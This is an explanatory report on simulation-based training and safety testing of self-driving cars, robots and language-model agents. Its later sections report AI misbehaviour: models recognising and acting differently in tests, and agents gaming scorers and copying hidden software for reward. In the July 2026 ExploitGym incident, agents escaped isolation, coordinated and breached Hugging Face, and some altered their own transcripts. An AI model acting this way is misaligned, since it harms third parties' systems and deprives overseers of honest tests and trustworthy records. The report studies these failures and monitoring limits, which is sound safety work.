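A formula calculated the reward, so human judging time was again zero. It rewarded reaching a destination and keeping to the lane, and penalised collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian and learned from all of them, which is called self-play. The weights in the formula varied between road users, so some drove cautiously and others would run red lights. When controlling a road user, the network received that user's weights but not the others', so it had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

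Most of this driving was uneventful too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues filtered out up to 80% of the steps, those in which the action turned out about as well as expected. Many skills still took a lot of practice. In one test, cars in several lanes had to merge into one lane around an obstruction. After about 3 million kilometres of driving, cars in the far lane sometimes merged successfully, and after 90 million all of them did so reliably.

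The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes recorded on real roads. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already in progress. They were judging their own system, but they also released videos of the collisions.

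In a longer test inside GIGAFLOW, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, while US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. This doesn't show that the policy is nearly four times as safe, because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy with its settings changed to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can't make claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a policy to it.

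At GIGAFLOW's training speed, simulating the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would take about 61 hours and, at the quoted rate of under $5 per million kilometres, would cost no more than about $2,200. But those miles would test only how the policy makes decisions in a simplified world, and RAND's distance is so large because cars can crash in so many different ways on real roads.

Later work suggests the result is promising but not yet easy to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's result with different simulation software and a changed training process, as a step towards driving in Tartu, Estonia. The policies did not perform as well as GIGAFLOW's.

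*SPACeR* (2025) also raises the concern that a policy trained among copies of itself may drive in ways people don't expect and so fail to coordinate with them. In a test of realism, GIGAFLOW's policy scored higher than several models trained on human driving, but driving like people is only part of coordinating with them.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses GIGAFLOW's largest omission, its lack of sensors. It describes policies that learn to drive from images by self-play. After a small adjustment to how they process images, the policies drove robustly on benchmarks made from real-world observations. These tests were still benchmarks, where failure is less dangerous than on a street.

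### What Waymo simulates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. The model generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive scenes.

According to Waymo (2026), engineers can change a simulated drive in three ways. They can change the car's route, change where other road users are or how they behave, or describe a new time of day or type of weather in words. For example, they might replay a drive in which the car gave way to find out whether it could safely have kept going. Older methods reconstruct a scene from recorded images, so the picture breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A generative model can fill in what the cameras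 didn't record.

This makes it possible to practise for events that the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. Such simulations can reveal a dangerous reaction before it happens on a street. They can't contribute much to an estimated crash rate, because the weighting formula requires the probability of each event, and nobody knows that probability for events this rare.

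They are also hard to check. As with DROPJ's imagined driving, a world model is least well supported in situations its recordings rarely cover. Ordinary videos can show the model what an elephant looks like, but not what Waymo's lidar would record. The simulation also becomes harder to keep stable the longer it runs. Waymo built a more efficient version of the model for long scenes.

By the time of the announcement, Waymo's software had driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. The announcement doesn't include a crash rate for either, or a figure for how often simulated results match real ones. Waymo publishes crash data separately, which is better evidence of safety than simulated mileage.

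Three years earlier, Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) had called the distance "not a meaningful measure of progress, without context". By the rule of three, a million miles without a death would rule out only death rates above 300 per 100 million miles. Two hundred million would rule out rates above 1.5, still above the human rate of 1.09. The fleet has driven far enough to learn a lot about injuries. At the human injury rate, it would have had about 154 reported injuries by then, and a much smaller number would be hard to explain by chance.

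However, the comparison has to use similar roads and similar ways of counting crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one estimate that human drivers in San Francisco crash once every 24,800 kilometres, which is about 33 times the national rate they give. A taxi fleet that drives mainly in cities could look dangerous compared with the national rate but safe compared with the San Francisco rate.

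### Measuring whether simulated results match real ones

To find out whether a simulator's results can be trusted, researchers test several policies both in the simulator and in the real world and compare the scores. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) ÷ √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Here sᵢ is policy i's simulated success rate, Rᵢ is its real success rate, and s̄ and R̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on an upward-sloping line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

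A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures how badly a simulator misranks policies. It comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that tested robot policies in simulated copies of real scenes. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. Otherwise it is zero. MMRV is the average of each policy's worst violation, so 0 is a perfect score. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good raises MMRV only slightly.

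Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the second and third policies in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.067. The correlation is 0.84. Both scores look good even though the simulated success rates are 15 to 30 points too low.

That error may not matter to an engineer who only wants to pick the best policy, but it matters a great deal for a safety claim such as "fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles", which depends on the actual death rate rather than on how policies rank.

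Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team applied both measures to a learned simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict what four cameras around a two-armed robot would see as it moved. They compared eight policies on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real-world trials, including later tests.

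The simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low, as in the invented example. People scored each eight-second video as a success or a failure. If each of the eight policies attempted each combination once, watching all the videos would take about 85 minutes. This kind of testing therefore still needs human judging time, but much less time than setting up hundreds of real scenes.

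The team also edited the starting images to add new objects or distracting toys, or to change the background, then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractors would hurt performance least and an unfamiliar target object would hurt it most. The correlation was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06, but neither figure is very precise because there were only a handful of conditions to compare. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to rank.

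The videos also showed why policies failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead. In simulated scenes with hazards, policies behaved in potentially unsafe ways, and the team then reproduced this behaviour on the real robot. Finding failures may be the safest use of an imperfect simulator, because a real test can confirm each one, though this does not protect against failures that the simulator misses.

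Good agreement between simulated and real results for one set of policies doesn't guarantee good agreement for the next. For example, MonoRace's drone policies had similar success rates to each other in simulation but different ones on the real track.

### More runs can't correct the simulator

The main objection to simulated safety tests is that extra runs reduce only one kind of error. If σ² is the variance of a single run's result and b is the simulator's own error, the expected squared error after n independent runs is

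σ²/n + b²

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second stays the same. In the earlier example, the assumed rate of cut-ins was one trip in 10,000, but the real rate was one in 2,000. With 100 simulated crashes, the estimate of 2 per million has a margin of error of about 20%. With 10,000 crashes the margin is 2%, so people would have more confidence in the estimate, but it would still be five times too low because the true rate is 10 per million.

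Neither rare-event sampling nor a faster simulator removes this error. Developers can address it by checking the simulator against real data, starting with the parts that are easy to measure. Recordings of ordinary traffic can show how often drivers cut in, and can also capture near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Track tests can show whether a real car brakes and steers like its simulated copy.

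The stronger check is to predict a real injury rate in advance, since deaths are too rare to use. Measuring an injury rate to within 20% takes about 96 injuries, or 125 million miles at human drivers' injury rate, and Waymo's fleet has driven further than that. A developer with such a fleet could publish the simulator's predicted injury rate beside the real one. A close match would make the simulator's predictions about deaths more believable, though fatal crashes may have causes that rarely lead to minor injuries.

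Even this check is harder for a safer car. If a fleet had only a fifth as many injuries per mile as human drivers, 200 million miles would produce about 31 injuries, enough to measure the rate only to within about 35%. Kalra and Paddock therefore expected the evidence to arrive slowly. They recommended pilot programmes on real roads, in which companies, insurers and the government share liability, and regulations that change as results come in.

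## Language-model agents trained and tested in simulated computer environments

Language-model agents work on computers, so developers can often train and test them on copies of the software they will use. The language model is the policy. It observes text, such as a web page's contents or a program's output, and acts by clicking, typing a command or calling a tool. It might practise on a copy of a shopping site or fix bugs in a copy of a code repository. Another model can simulate the tools it calls or the customer it serves.

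A program or another model usually grades the agent's attempts. A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, or whether an online shopping basket contains the right product. When a task has no simple check, another model grades the attempt against written criteria. People still write the tasks and criteria, but they spend almost no time judging each attempt, so developers can run thousands of attempts at once.

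### What "faster than real time" means for software

A simulated robot falls at a speed set by physics, but a web page mostly waits until the agent clicks. There are no simulated seconds to count, so the real-time factor has no exact equivalent here. The useful comparison is how long an attempt takes with the real software and with its replacement:

attempt time = steps × (model time + environment time)

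Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each one spends 10 seconds writing its reasoning and action and 5 seconds waiting for the site to respond. The attempt takes 300 seconds. If the site responded instantly, it would take 200 seconds, so speeding up the environment can make practice at most 1.5 times faster. Further gains have to come from a faster model or from running more copies of the environment at once, each of which needs computing power for its own agent.

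Real software can also be slow and awkward to practise on. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) that many environments need a virtual machine or something similar for each copy, which makes large batches expensive. Many cannot be reliably reset after an attempt, and some actions, such as deleting an item from a live website, cannot be undone.

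### DreamGym: a model predicts what the website would do

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built DreamGym, which replaces the real environment with a language model's predictions. It is a world model made of text, and it works in five steps:

1. Learn from recordings. A language model adds an explanation to each recorded step of why the action led to the next state. A second, fairly small model then learns to write such explanations and predict the next state. It predicts a short list of what is on the page instead of the page's full code.
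2. Practise. The agent acts, and the second model predicts what happens next. To keep its predictions consistent, it receives the task, the history of the attempt and similar steps from a store of past experience.
3. Grade. The same model gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Write new tasks, as harder variations of those the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

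The reason for the fifth step is clearest with GRPO, one of the two algorithms that Chen and colleagues used. GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of eight attempts succeed, the rewards' average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. DreamGym therefore prioritizes tasks with high reward variance. For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, 0.11 when one in eight does and 0 when none do.

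Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents in three standard environments: WebShop (a shopping site), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena (realistic websites). The table shows success rates averaged over three language models and two learning algorithms.

| Environment | Trained on 80,000 real steps | Trained only in DreamGym | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
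| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Agents trained only in DreamGym did nearly as well on WebShop as agents trained in the real environment, and somewhat worse on ALFWorld. Agents that also trained for 5,000 steps in the real environment, a sixteenth of the usual number, outperformed agents trained entirely there in 15 of 18 comparisons. On WebArena, training with DreamGym took a third to a fifth as long as training in the real environment.

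Chen and colleagues' WebArena results include no success rate above 14.5%, although they write of rates above 30%. They probably meant the relative improvement over the best alternative, which does exceed 30%.

The reduction in real interaction also excludes the recordings used to train the predicting model. In separate tests, Chen and colleagues varied the number of recorded steps and got competitive results with 2,000 to 10,000. These recordings came from public collections, but a company with an unusual internal system would have to make its own.

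### Better practice than the real thing

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), from the Qwen team, describes a model that learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web searches and phone apps. In one experiment, an agent practised searching in invented worlds, where every result was fictional, and its score on a real search benchmark rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6.

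The Qwen team instructed the simulated search engine to hint at answers without giving them in full. This made it better practice than the live engine, because the agent had to open pages and read them. During training with the simulated engine, the number of pages the agent opened per task rose from about 2.5 to 4. With the live engine, it fell to 1.5, because the summaries in real search results often contained enough information.

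Simulated practice with office and software tools hardly helped unless the simulator received detailed instructions about the state of each system and which errors to produce. Scores on one benchmark fell slightly without these instructions, from 32.4 to 31.5, but rose to 36.1 with them. The simulator's quality mattered too. Training with Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator raised scores on two benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points. When the team used a general-purpose Qwen model instead, the first score rose by 1.3 points and the second did not improve.

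Simulated software isn't necessarily fast. Qwen-AgentWorld writes out its reasoning before each prediction, and in a sample of 129 predictions it corrected itself about ten times in each. For a command that a real computer finishes in milliseconds, the prediction must take far longer. In such cases, simulation gives developers control over what happens, or access to systems they can't safely copy.

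The same approach now extends to AI research, where each experiment can take hours. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts the results of proposed experiments. The researchers run only a few of the most promising ones and add the actual results to the records the model uses to make predictions, much as Swift's developers corrected their simulator with a few real flights.

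All these simulators are inaccurate. Even the best version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100 when another model compared its predictions with real responses, and only 37.8 on web searches. These errors matter more in safety testing than in training. A test in the real environment can show afterwards whether training taught the agent anything useful, but a simulated safety test is often the last check before people use the agent.

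### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because the text it reads can show that the situation is a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. The testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The summary of a talk by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), gives the same final figure but attributes the starting figure, given as 1% to 2%, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is hard to reconcile with another Apollo result, cited in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the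 runs in which it schemed. The low figure more likely describes the start of the experimental run.

Li and colleagues also cite a steeper rise in a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% over its training. The tests differed, so the percentages aren't comparable across models. The percentages also don't measure how many tests a model recognises, since it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

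Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 records of conversations and computer work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test, and scored the record by the share of answers that said it did. The models scored a random test record higher than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

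These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they would think of it unprompted or act on it. The figures also depend on the models answering honestly and on which real records were chosen, because all the models judged records of Claude's work to be more like real use than records of other models' work.

Findings differ on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. Both findings can be true if what a model writes about a test is a poor guide to whether recognising the test affects its actions. The same paper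 also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

The possible error is easy to calculate. If an agent recognises a share a of tests, and misbehaves at rate m₁ when it does and m₂ when it doesn't, the test measures

measured rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

Suppose the agent misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, 5% of tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and 0.5% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%, less than a third of the true rate. As with the errors in simulated traffic, running more tests doesn't reduce this error. Tests can also overstate the rate, as Li and colleagues note, if a model behaves worse because it treats the consequences as unreal.

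Correcting for the error would require knowing when the model has recognised a test, and that is becoming harder to tell. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to the account of this work on OpenAI's alignment site, the model's reasoning had become so elaborate by the end of training that the researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

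### The July 2026 incident

The second problem for safety tests is that agents in a supposedly closed environment may reach real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and relied on isolation instead. The tens of thousands of agents were not supposed to be able to contact one another or freely access the internet.

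OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research as outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, and that they downloaded four private code repositories.

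Broken tasks and automated grading help explain why. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the scoring program pass them anyway. Within hours they could produce the correct answers, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

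On either account, this was reward exploitation that training had encouraged. In an earlier task OpenAI describes, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating had increased during the training that led to the model behind most of the attack.

People also had chances to stop the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings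 and failed to act on them.

### More activity than people can read

The agents produced their 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all once.

The full records are far longer. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years of full-time work.

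They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

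Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand but had to rely heavily on the analysis. They noticed no lies in it, but say they might not have been able to detect any. Still, they could not have investigated the incident in the time available without it.

The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different action from the one it took. All the cases they found were small, easily spotted experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

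### What automated monitoring adds

Reading the record of an attack afterwards can help explain it, but it's too late to prevent it. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitors, which examine agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing and alert staff to signs of cheating or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI claims the current system would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

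The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was describing its own system, after studying the incident and improving its detection of that kind of behaviour. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that detects this attack may miss a different one. Monitoring agents' reasoning also becomes less useful if the reasoning gets harder to interpret, as it did in the work with Apollo.

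False alarms matter because people have to answer them. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Suppose a test has 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alert about 1% of them. Staff would receive 200 false alerts, and spending half an hour on each would take 100 hours. They would have much less to read than without the monitor, but would still have to find the real attack among the false alarms. In June, staff examined a real warning and let the test continue.
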